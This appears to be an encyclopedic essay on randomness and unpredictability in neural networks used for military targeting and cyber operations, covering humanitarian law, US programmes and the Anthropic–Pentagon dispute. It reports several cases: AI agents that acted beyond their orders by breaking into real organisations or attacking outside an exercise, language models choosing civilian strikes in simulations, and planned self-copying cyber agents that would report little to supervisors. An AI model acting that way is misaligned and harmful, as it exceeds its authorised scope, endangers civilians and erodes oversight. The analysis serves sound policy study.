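# Random Behaviour in Neural Networks and Precise Targeting in Cyber and Military Operations

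## Neural policies, randomness and what counts as the intended target

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Armed forces use such networks to pick out vehicles in drone footage, guide aircraft and rank possible targets, and have begun to build them into software that breaks into computers. Each use has an intended target, but it is harder to predict whether a network will keep to it than whether an artillery shell will. The same network may act differently when given the same task twice, and nobody can tell from its numbers what it will do in a new situation.

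### Policies, chance and prediction

A neural policy is a trained neural network that takes in observations and outputs actions, or probabilities of actions. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. There, a policy is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking each available action $a$ in each situation $s$.

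Take a drone that its operator has sent after a particular lorry, A. A similar lorry, B, is on the same road. The policy takes in the camera image and puts out three numbers:

$$\pi(\text{follow A} \mid s) = 0.90, \quad \pi(\text{follow B} \mid s) = 0.08, \quad \pi(\text{break off} \mid s) = 0.02$$

To choose a single action from these probabilities, the software uses sampling, which means it draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.90, the drone follows A. If it is between 0.90 and 0.98, the drone follows B, and if it is higher, the drone breaks off. The road and the image can be identical in a run that ends at A and a run that ends at B, with only the draw differing. Over ten launches with the same image and independent draws, the chance that at least one drone follows B is $1 - 0.92^{10}$, or about 57%.

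The designers could have the software take the most probable action every time, and then the drone would always follow A. A system that gives exactly the same output whenever its input is exactly the same is deterministic. (Some variation can survive even this change, for reasons that lie in the hardware and software.)

A deterministic system can still be unpredictable, in the sense that people cannot say in advance what it will do in conditions it has not met. For example, a classifier, a network that sorts images into categories, might label every flatbed lorry carrying drainpipes as a rocket launcher. It is deterministic because it always gives the same label to the same photograph. But if its training and test images included no such lorries, its owners will learn of the mistake only when the classifier encounters one, perhaps over a battlefield. A random process can also be predictable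 in aggregate. Six thousand rolls of a fair die will produce roughly a thousand of each number, though nobody can predict any single roll.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, offer a way to put a number on repeatability. They run each task several times, take the success rate $\hat{p}$ and compute $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$. A system that succeeds half the time scores 0. One that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. By this measure the sampling drone, which follows the right lorry 90% of the time, scores 0.64 and the drainpipe classifier a perfect 1, which is a fair warning about how much comfort to take from consistency alone. Average accuracy has its own blind spot, as the same paper points out: it cannot separate a system that fails every time on the same few tasks from one that fails at random equally often. Testing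 15 models on two benchmarks, the researchers found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. (They use "predictability" more narrowly, for whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.)

Many of the systems now in dispute choose a long series of actions. An agent is a model together with the tools, memory and loop that let it act over many steps. The model proposes a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) write in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that variation builds up along this chain because each output becomes the next input, so a test case that testers can reproduce exactly still yields a range of courses of action. If an agent had a 1% chance of a serious wrong turn at each step, and the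 steps were independent, about 40% of 50-step runs would include at least one. Real steps are not independent, so the true figure could be better or worse, because an early mistake may lead to others or the agent may notice it and go back.

### How an attack reaches the wrong target

A wrong-target action is an attack or intrusion against a person, object or computer system that the operator did not mean to affect. It can happen by chance, but it also has other causes.

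The drone that follows lorry B on roughly one launch in twelve shows run-to-run variation, meaning that the same system behaves differently when it repeats the same task. A cyber counterpart would be an agent ordered to disable one server. It goes straight to that server in nineteen rehearsals, but in the twentieth it happens to try a stolen password on a neighbouring company's machine, gets in, and continues its operation from that machine.

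Misidentification means taking one thing for another, often in the same way every time. The drainpipe lorry is a physical example. In a network, an agent might look for an enemy server at its old internet address, which the hosting company has since leased to a dental practice. The agent will break into the practice's records each time it runs. Turning off sampling would not prevent this error or the one involving the lorry.

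With mistaken scope, the system recognises the object correctly but acts on a false belief about which targets the task covers or whether they are real. An armed drone ordered to stop all vehicles leaving a compound may classify an ambulance correctly and still count it among "all vehicles". An agent in a hacking exercise may find a way out of the practice network and attack a real firm as though it were part of the exercise. Loose instructions make such errors more likely. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software, lists ambiguous task wording and chance during execution among the reasons an agent may fail when it repeats a task it has completed once.

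That finding also shows that the causes can occur together. An agent may interpret the same ambiguous order differently from one run to the next, which combines mistaken scope with run-to-run variation. An investigator can partly separate the two by replaying the same case many times, because an error that recurs on every run is not due to chance.

An attack can hit its intended target and still cause collateral damage, which is harm to civilians, civilian objects or uninvolved computer systems that were not the target. For example, a missile can destroy the right lorry but also kill a passer-by, and malware can disable the right server but also take down a clinic's records on the same machine.

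### The intended target and the lawful one

A target is not lawful just because an operator intends to attack it. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places three duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians.

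An attack that precisely hits the school its commander chose, with only pupils inside, is therefore a plain breach of distinction even though the weapon hit its intended target. If a weapon strays from one enemy tank to another, it has hit the wrong target, but the attack may not have broken any rule.

The difference matters most when the network chooses the target. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, played nations in conflict and selected what to strike. All three selected civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. These models are now old, and nobody had adapted them for military work. The simulations also covered three regions, so some of the spread reflects the setting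 rather than chance. Because no human had assigned the models a target, the figures measure unlawful choices rather than deviations from an intended target.

### Two American programmes

A person's chance of catching an error depends on the kind of system. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain a neural network, and a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles by fixed rules can meet the definition. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. Agents can be used in either, and in 2026 the United States had a programme of each kind under way.

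The decision-support programme is Agent Network. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a June 2026 press release from the Department of War (until recently called the Department of Defense), describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". According to the release, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The regional commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners, and the contractors include Lumbra and Palantir, the company behind the Pentagon's existing Maven Smart System.

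A commander's approval is a safeguard, but it comes only after the agents have produced their options. An option can name the wrong building, and two officers who put the same question to the same agents may see different lists. The commander then has to spot the fault in options that took seconds to generate. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge as offices across the department begin to deploy them (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

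The department has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but its announcement contains no results. Richard and colleagues start from that promise. They drew 240 testing practices from public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and identified eight assumptions that the practices rely on, including that a system's behaviour repeats from trial to trial. They argue that agents weaken all eight, so a programme can pass its tests without anyone having good grounds to infer how it will behave in the field. They think narrower claims are still possible, for instance about a tightly bounded mission. They base their argument on documents and ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already do better.

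The office that leads Agent Network has since changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's existing programmes continue, but that in November its website listed only two officials and spokespersons would not confirm who was running Maven.

ECHOTRIBBLE is closer to an autonomous weapon. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) disclosed the project in October, drawing on documents from Army Cyber Command, which runs the US Army's defensive and offensive network operations. The command wants agents that navigate networks on their own, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". A question-and-answer sheet for contractors describes the project as "primarily focused" on offensive missions and explains that neutralising a target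 can mean disabling it, temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. As recently as April, officials had told Axios that an Army exercise with technology companies concerned the security of the Army's own networks, not the use of AI in attack (*Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026).

Public records confirm part of this. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found a page where the project's organisers write that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". In an example from slides for a vendors' event in June, the tool starts from one laptop, searches the local network for other machines and builds a version of itself to suit each kind, whether iPad, Mac or Windows PC. If each copy makes its own random draws, one operation contains many runs, each of which may behave differently. Even if each copy is unlikely to stray, the chance that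 at least one does grows with every device.

The documents do provide for some control. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) relays Biddle's account that the Army could set "predefined triggers" for what and where to attack. According to the same account, the agents would report back as little as possible to stay hidden, which would leave a supervisor few chances to correct an agent that went astray. The command did not answer Biddle's questions about safeguards. Hyrum Anderson, who heads an AI security firm, worried less about an agent's destination than about its route. An agent might pass through an American water utility because the adversary had staged its operation there, and take the utility down too. The intrusion would be a wrong-target action even if the agent went on to reach the intended server.

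All this was still a plan when Stanciuc wrote on 20 October. Companies had sent in 65 white papers, five had made presentations, and on 8 October the organisers had picked one bid, but the contract was not yet signed. The June slides scheduled a prototype for about 23 November, some six months after the start of work. Six months from an October contract would run into the spring of 2027. The underlying AI capability is more advanced than the procurement. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) cites British government tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, though it struggled against a hardened, actively defended network. Agents had also broken into several real organisations' systems during 2026 without any order to attack.

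People who agree on these facts still disagree about what they imply. Some hold that nobody may use a weapon whose behaviour its operators cannot foresee, because they cannot then direct it at a lawful target or judge the harm beforehand. Others answer that every weapon is somewhat imprecise, and that a commander only needs to know that the error rate is low enough for the purpose. A third group would accept a network whose behaviour varies if something other than the network enforces fixed limits on where it can go and what it can affect.

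## The view that an unpredictable weapon may not be used

The legal case against unpredictable weapons rests on the duty of attackers to direct each attack at a specific military objective and keep its effects within limits. They can do neither without foreseeing, at least roughly, what the weapon will do. On this view, they may not use a weapon whose behaviour they cannot foresee even roughly.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, gives the fullest version of the argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from October 2025. It reissued the paper in March 2026 with an executive summary and editorial changes.

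### From aiming to foreseeing

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one, or uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The United States never ratified the treaty, but the ICRC regards this ban as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

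The operator of an autonomous weapon chooses a target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of tank, rather than a specific target. The weapon strikes whatever its sensors match to that profile, so the operator does not know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that, because nobody intervenes after activation, whoever activates the weapon must first assess every strike that might follow, across the whole area and period of operation, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. It describes activating the weapon without being able to do this as "tantamount to blind firing".

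The paper gives the example of an operator who sends an autonomous weapon after enemy troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could also trigger it. This is an indiscriminate attack. Activating the weapon without knowing what else might trigger it is also an indiscriminate attack. The operator's ignorance is enough for a breach, even if the weapon happens to hit only troop carriers.

Customary law bans a weapon as indiscriminate by nature if it cannot be used lawfully in normal or expected circumstances. The ICRC includes in this class any autonomous weapon so opaque that its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it does. It is most concerned about systems that keep learning after an attack has begun. It also doubts that a commander could direct a swarm whose behaviour can be described only in probabilities.

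Article 36 applies the same demand earlier, by requiring a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state's lawyers have to do this from documents and trials, so they need to be able to predict how the weapon will behave in places where nobody has yet tried it. The ICRC holds that the state must review the weapon again if learning later changes how it selects or engages targets. On that reasoning, if a supplier replaced the network with a newer version every few weeks, each replacement would require another review.

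Under the duty of precaution in Article 57, attackers must verify the target, choose their weapons and methods with civilian harm in mind, and call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military. An operator cannot verify an object that the weapon has yet to select, or call off a strike that is over before a person could react. The ICRC does not accept speed as an excuse. If the attacker could feasibly have used another weapon that left time for a person to step in and spare civilians, the rules may require that weapon instead. But the duty depends on the available alternatives, so an attacker whose only other option is unguided artillery could cite the same article in favour of the autonomous weapon.

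A weapon has no duties, so the people who activate it have to take responsibility in advance for what it may do. This answers the objection that commanders send soldiers into battle even though soldiers are unpredictable too. Soldiers are themselves bound by rules, and a court can try a soldier who shoots a prisoner.

### How much foresight is enough

The strength of the argument depends on how much foresight it requires. The ICRC writes of effects that a user can "sufficiently" predict, and of a user who is "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate. Its demand elsewhere that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law is therefore not meant literally. Taken literally, it would rule out every weapon, since shells sometimes fall short and fuses sometimes fail.

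This view leaves open whether knowing a probability counts as foresight. The ICRC's remark about swarms suggests that it may not. Yet the proportionality rule refers to civilian harm that an attacker may "expect", and artillery officers have long used tables of how widely shells scatter to plan their fire. If probabilities were never enough, the ban would cover most artillery. A more defensible version would require commanders to know what kinds of things the weapon may strike by mistake, and about how often, where they plan to use it.

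Under that version, randomness is not the main problem. If the operator of the drone that follows the wrong lorry on 8% of launches knows that figure, the operator can foresee the error. Leaving the sampling on is still a problem under Article 57, because turning it off would remove the error with almost no drawback, and the operator could hardly claim to have taken every feasible precaution. The deterministic classifier that mistakes pipe lorries for rocket launchers fails the test of foresight completely, because its owners do not know the error exists and so cannot plan around it or weigh it.

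The ICRC also fails to separate understanding, prediction and explanation, though people can have one without the others. In its executive summary, it asks states to prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict "or" explain, but the recommendations inside the paper use "and". If a failure to explain were enough for a ban, almost no large neural network could pass, since nobody can yet fully explain why one produces a given output. Article 51(4) does not seem to require that much. A gunner can aim a shell without knowing the chemistry of the propellant. Explanation matters more for the Article 36 review, because a reviewer who knows why a network works has more reason to expect it to work in a new setting.

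### Martić and Gotovina

Judges have had to decide the legal significance of scatter in rocket and shell fire, though not in neural networks. The two most relevant cases were heard at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

In May 1995 Milan Martić, the leader of a breakaway Serb territory in Croatia, ordered Orkan rocket attacks on Zagreb that killed seven people and injured more than 200. The Orkan is unguided, and each of these rockets released 288 bomblets over about two hectares. At its maximum range of 50 kilometres, a rocket could burst about 1,000 metres from its intended point, and Martić's forces fired from close to that range. If burst points were spread evenly over a circle of that radius, about 314 hectares, which is a simplification, each rocket would have had about a 0.6% chance of covering its target point. The defence argued that there were military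 targets in the city. In 2007 the trial judges found that the rocket, given its characteristics and the firing distance, was incapable of hitting specific targets, and they called it an indiscriminate weapon. The appeal judges upheld Martić's convictions for the Zagreb attacks in 2008.

The case supports the ICRC on one point, which is that a weapon can be too inaccurate to use in a place even if military targets are there. But the Orkan was predictable because its scatter was known, and the judges relied on that knowledge. They found that those involved knew what firing it on Zagreb would do, and that by the second day news coverage of the first attack had removed any doubt. Martić is therefore a ruling against a weapon with a known and very large error, and it does not decide whether a weapon whose error nobody knows may be used.

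The judges' reasoning about range also applies to networks, with the amount of civilian traffic taking the place of distance. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 95% of rocket launchers and wrongly flags one civilian lorry in a thousand. In a desert with five launchers and no other vehicles, it will flag no civilians. If the same launchers are beside a motorway that carries 5,000 civilian lorries while the weapon is active, it will also flag about five of the lorries, and about half its strikes would hit the wrong vehicle. A lawyer following Martić could call the weapon lawful in the desert and indiscriminate beside the motorway. But Orkan gunners knew how scatter grew with range, whereas the one-in-a-thousand figure comes from test images. It may be far too low on a motorway that serves a pipe factory, where lorries carrying pipes could look like launchers.

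In the second case, the judges chose the margin of error themselves. General Ante Gotovina commanded Croatian forces that shelled Knin and three other towns in August 1995. To decide whether he had attacked the towns themselves rather than military targets within them, the trial judges looked at where the shells had landed. They assumed that any shell landing within 200 metres of a military target had been aimed at it, and they treated shells that landed further away as evidence of an unlawful attack. In 2011 they sentenced him to 24 years in prison.

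All five appeal judges agreed in 2012 that the trial judges had been wrong to use a 200-metre margin. The trial judges had not based the number on any evidence, and they had applied it to all four towns although the guns fired from different distances. Three of the five appeal judges acquitted Gotovina. The two dissenters thought that the other evidence, including his order to put the towns under artillery fire, deserved more weight. The appeal ruling was about proof and did not say what the right margin would have been, so the judgment gives no figure for how accurate a weapon must be.

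The Gotovina appeal ruling on proof creates a difficulty for anyone investigating a neural network. A missile that misclassifies a pipe lorry as a launcher may land exactly where the system aimed it. A direct hit on a builders' yard three kilometres from the nearest launcher looks deliberate if distance is the only test. To tell a mistake from a crime, investigators would need to know how often the network confuses pipe lorries with launchers under the conditions of that day. A court that followed the Gotovina appeal would want evidence for that figure, and often nobody will have any.

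The cases expose a gap in the argument from unpredictability, because not knowing what a weapon will do can make the weapon unlawful but also help its user in court. Martić's judges could convict because the people involved knew what the rocket would do. An operator who did not know what a network would do may have broken the rule against blind firing, but a prosecutor will find it harder to show that this operator meant to attack civilians or knew that civilians would die. This is a practical reason to deal with such weapons by review or treaty before anyone uses them.

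### What each advocate would forbid

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently foresee, as well as those that target human beings. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons, such as a ship's automatic gun that shoots down missiles, under restrictions. They could strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only in a limited area, for a limited time, away from civilians, and with a person able to step in. The ICRC says armed forces already use most of their autonomous weapons in roughly this way.

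The ICRC's paper does not cover decision-support systems such as Agent Network, the Pentagon's programme for generating target options. Its definition also excludes weapons that merely lock on to a target chosen beforehand. The drone sent after lorry A is therefore a borderline case, because its operator chose the lorry but its policy can follow a different one. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence". States disagree about whether disabling a computer without physically damaging it counts as one, so these rules might not apply at all to a cyber agent that deleted a company's files by mistake.

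Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, proposes restricting a technology rather than a kind of weapon. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, she would bar generative AI from controlling or guiding any weapon until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations, which are wholly or partly fabricated outputs. Generative AI includes the language models that drive most current agents.

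Her ban goes further than the ICRC's in one respect, because she thinks generative AI is not ready even to assist the people who operate weapons. She argues that when a system produces many false reports under time pressure, its supervisors become overloaded and start to accept its suggestions without checking them, so a commander's approval would add little safety.

Some of her evidence is out of date. She cites tests in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, made a successful plan on its own in about 12% of attempts, and others in which it solved 10.3% of route-planning problems. We can't judge the models of late 2026 by these results. She also overstates her case when she writes that neural networks give different outputs every time they run on the same input. The pipe-lorry classifier always gives the same output for the same input.

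Cummings's evidence from self-driving cars has lasted better, because it concerns networks that control heavy machines among people. In March 2023 a car operated by the company Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Its sensors had detected the bus, but its software had in effect filtered out the rear half. Cummings reports that missed objects account for about 10% of the self-driving crashes in US federal data. She attributes twice as many to false detections, in which a car brakes hard for something that is not there and another car hits it from behind.

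Greater capability alone does not meet her condition that errors be predictable. A model can make fewer mistakes while the remaining ones are as hard to foresee as before. Rabanser and colleagues, as noted earlier, found that reliability had improved much less than capability. She thinks nobody can eliminate hallucinations, so she wants to know the conditions that make them likely. If shadows in tunnels cause false detections, for example, engineers could fit brighter headlights. Her condition is close to the moderate reading of the ICRC's test, in which the user has to know where the errors lie.

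She admits that her proposal to keep generative AI out of weapons would also slow the research that might one day justify allowing it, because developers find many faults in neural networks only by using them in the real world. She wants governments to pay for physical test ranges where developers could find those faults without endangering the public.

Cummings proposed a milder remedy in a later paper on military AI as a whole. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) calls for strict governance and testing "rather than outright bans" on AI-enabled weapons, because AI has so many civilian uses. It still describes generative and agentic AI as "highly unsuitable for weapons systems". The two positions are consistent if she would regulate AI-enabled weapons in general and keep generative AI out of them for now, though the later paper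 emphasizes testing.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes the most limited position of the three. He wrote on 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that such weapons lack the judgement of trained troops and would need proper guardrails, "which don't exist today". But he accepted partly autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He said he had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

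Engineers could in principle remove Amodei's objection. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons could also allow a network that people had learned to predict. Its ban on weapons that target people would still rule out using such a network to target people, because the ICRC thinks no target profile can capture all the ways a person may surrender or lie wounded.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

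Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts the dispute behind Amodei's statement, drawing on the later court opinion. Anthropic's contract terms ruled out two uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept similar wording, and Amodei refused in his statement. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

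The government's public reply was mostly about who controls military operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was over a right the Pentagon wanted but had no stated plan to use.

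The government also argued from unpredictability, but to the opposite conclusion. Hegseth's side warned that a model with too many restrictions might stop working in the middle of an operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, two of the three appeal judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's distrust of the vendor were together reason enough for the designation. Anthropic feared that a model would strike when it should not, and the department feared that one would refuse when it should act, so both sides assumed that nobody can be sure what the model will do.

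The courts have split. Hegseth had made the designation under two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under one of them as what Kelley (2026) called "unlawful retaliation" in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Lin called the government's supporting record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from dealing with the company.

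On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

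These cases are about procurement law and the Constitution. The judges have not had to decide whether a weapon under Claude's control could satisfy Article 51(4), and a final victory for either side would not settle that question. The phrase "any lawful use" does not settle it either. If the ICRC is right about existing law, that phrase already excludes an unpredictable autonomous weapon, but the contract would leave the department to judge whether a weapon fits that description.

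### The treaty talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them. In 2026 the talks seemed for a time to be making progress. An expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. The ICRC had commented on the draft in August, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It said that the proposed elements reflected areas where states' views had converged, and that they were a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty.

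The convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in November, did not authorise treaty negotiations. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding agreement, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, attributes the collapse to Russia and dates it to just before 5am on 21 November, after an all-night session.

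The ICRC partly shares Russia's view of existing law. It also holds that the present rules prohibit unpredictable weapons, even without a new treaty. It wants a treaty because states disagree about what the rules require, and because it thinks bans work best before a weapon spreads. It mainly compares these weapons to landmines, which victims set off and which it regards as simple autonomous weapons. States restricted mines in 1980 and again in 1996. Most then decided that restrictions were not enough and agreed in 1997 to ban mines that a person triggers, but by then mines had already caused great harm to civilians.

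The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, "to elaborate by consensus" an international instrument, instead of a treaty mandate. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended this as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC said it "regrets" the outcome. States will decide whether the text will be binding only after it is drafted.

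## The view that every weapon scatters and a known error rate is enough

No weapon always hits what its operator aims at. Wind pushes shells off course, fuses fail, and tired crews bomb the wrong bridge. Many military lawyers and officers therefore conclude that armies already know how to manage a neural policy that sometimes attacks the wrong thing. Testers measure how often the weapon goes wrong, and the commander uses that rate to decide whether the expected harm is acceptable in a particular place.

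### Why the law tolerates error

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, an early defence of these weapons under international humanitarian law (IHL), Schmitt (2013) separates the lawfulness of a weapon from the lawfulness of an attack with it. He cites Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the laws of war, who wrote that indiscriminate use in one engagement does not "stain the weapons themselves". On this reasoning, a classifier that would be indiscriminate beside a busy motorway may still be lawful in an empty desert. Schmitt is replying to critics who, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), object to the technical character of the weapons as well as to bad decisions by the people using them.

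Another common objection is that a machine cannot weigh civilian lives against military advantage. *Autonomous Weapons*, an article on how existing law can regulate such systems, answers that the law places its duties on humans, who cannot delegate them to machines. The person who launches the weapon must therefore make that judgement, and the weapon's error rate is part of what that person needs to know.

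Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher add in *Out of the loop* that the rules balance a state's interest in winning against its interest in limiting harm, so misreading them upsets that balance. If lawyers rejected every weapon with a known chance of error, armies would fight with the weapons that remained, and the people using them make mistakes too. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

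The Pentagon's Law of War Manual takes much the same position. It finds no specific ban on autonomy in weapons and puts the legal duties on the person using them. It suggests precautions such as monitoring the weapon or building it to switch off after a set time. *Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), a reading packet of excerpts from the manual, cautions that the manual gives the department's views and is not a "reflection of international consensus".

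In July 2023 the US Defense Department revised its guidance on how to decide whether a target is lawful (*Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*). Attackers must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives. The manual does not express this as a percentage, so a programmer cannot use it to determine how confident a classifier should be before a weapon fires. The Lieber Institute's commentary on automation, *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, points out that what counts as "feasible" verification has changed as armies found better ways to gather and combine information. So an error rate that was acceptable when nothing better existed may become unacceptable later.

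### What American policy requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first American policy on autonomy in weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was due by 3 September, but the department appears not to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to its policy.

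The directive comes close to adopting the error-rate view. It defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures that lead to such engagements. The glossary defines minimising as reducing them "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and specifies that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

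But the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, so readers can't tell from the public text whether one wrong target in a hundred is too many. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", without stating any. The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements of these weapons. For AI, the directive calls for testable requirements that implement the department's ethical principles, one of which is reliability.

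Senior officials make that judgement case by case. Three of them must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment can require a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the process for urgent military need. Congress addressed notification of such waivers in the defence act for fiscal year 2026 (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). The review may have been little used in its early years. Breaking Defense reported in 2019 that, according to a spokesperson, no weapon had yet been required to go through it.

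Several kinds of system do not need the review. One is a semi-autonomous weapon, which is "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. The drone sent after lorry A would probably qualify, even though it follows lorry B on 8% of launches. The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so it does not cover ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's project for agents that attack networks. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which may include the Pentagon's target-proposing Agent Network. CSIS favours treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

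The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it defines autonomous weapons to include those that need no further intervention after activation. A defence official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which may be true in practice, though the text does not require it. A Senate defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, a phrase it does not define. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported a Senate committee's approval of the bill in July.

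Measuring an error rate also requires agreement on what counts as an error. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis in Just Security, describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, but the formation scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks and destroys one from another unit, testers could record either a success or an unintended engagement, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not settle which is correct.

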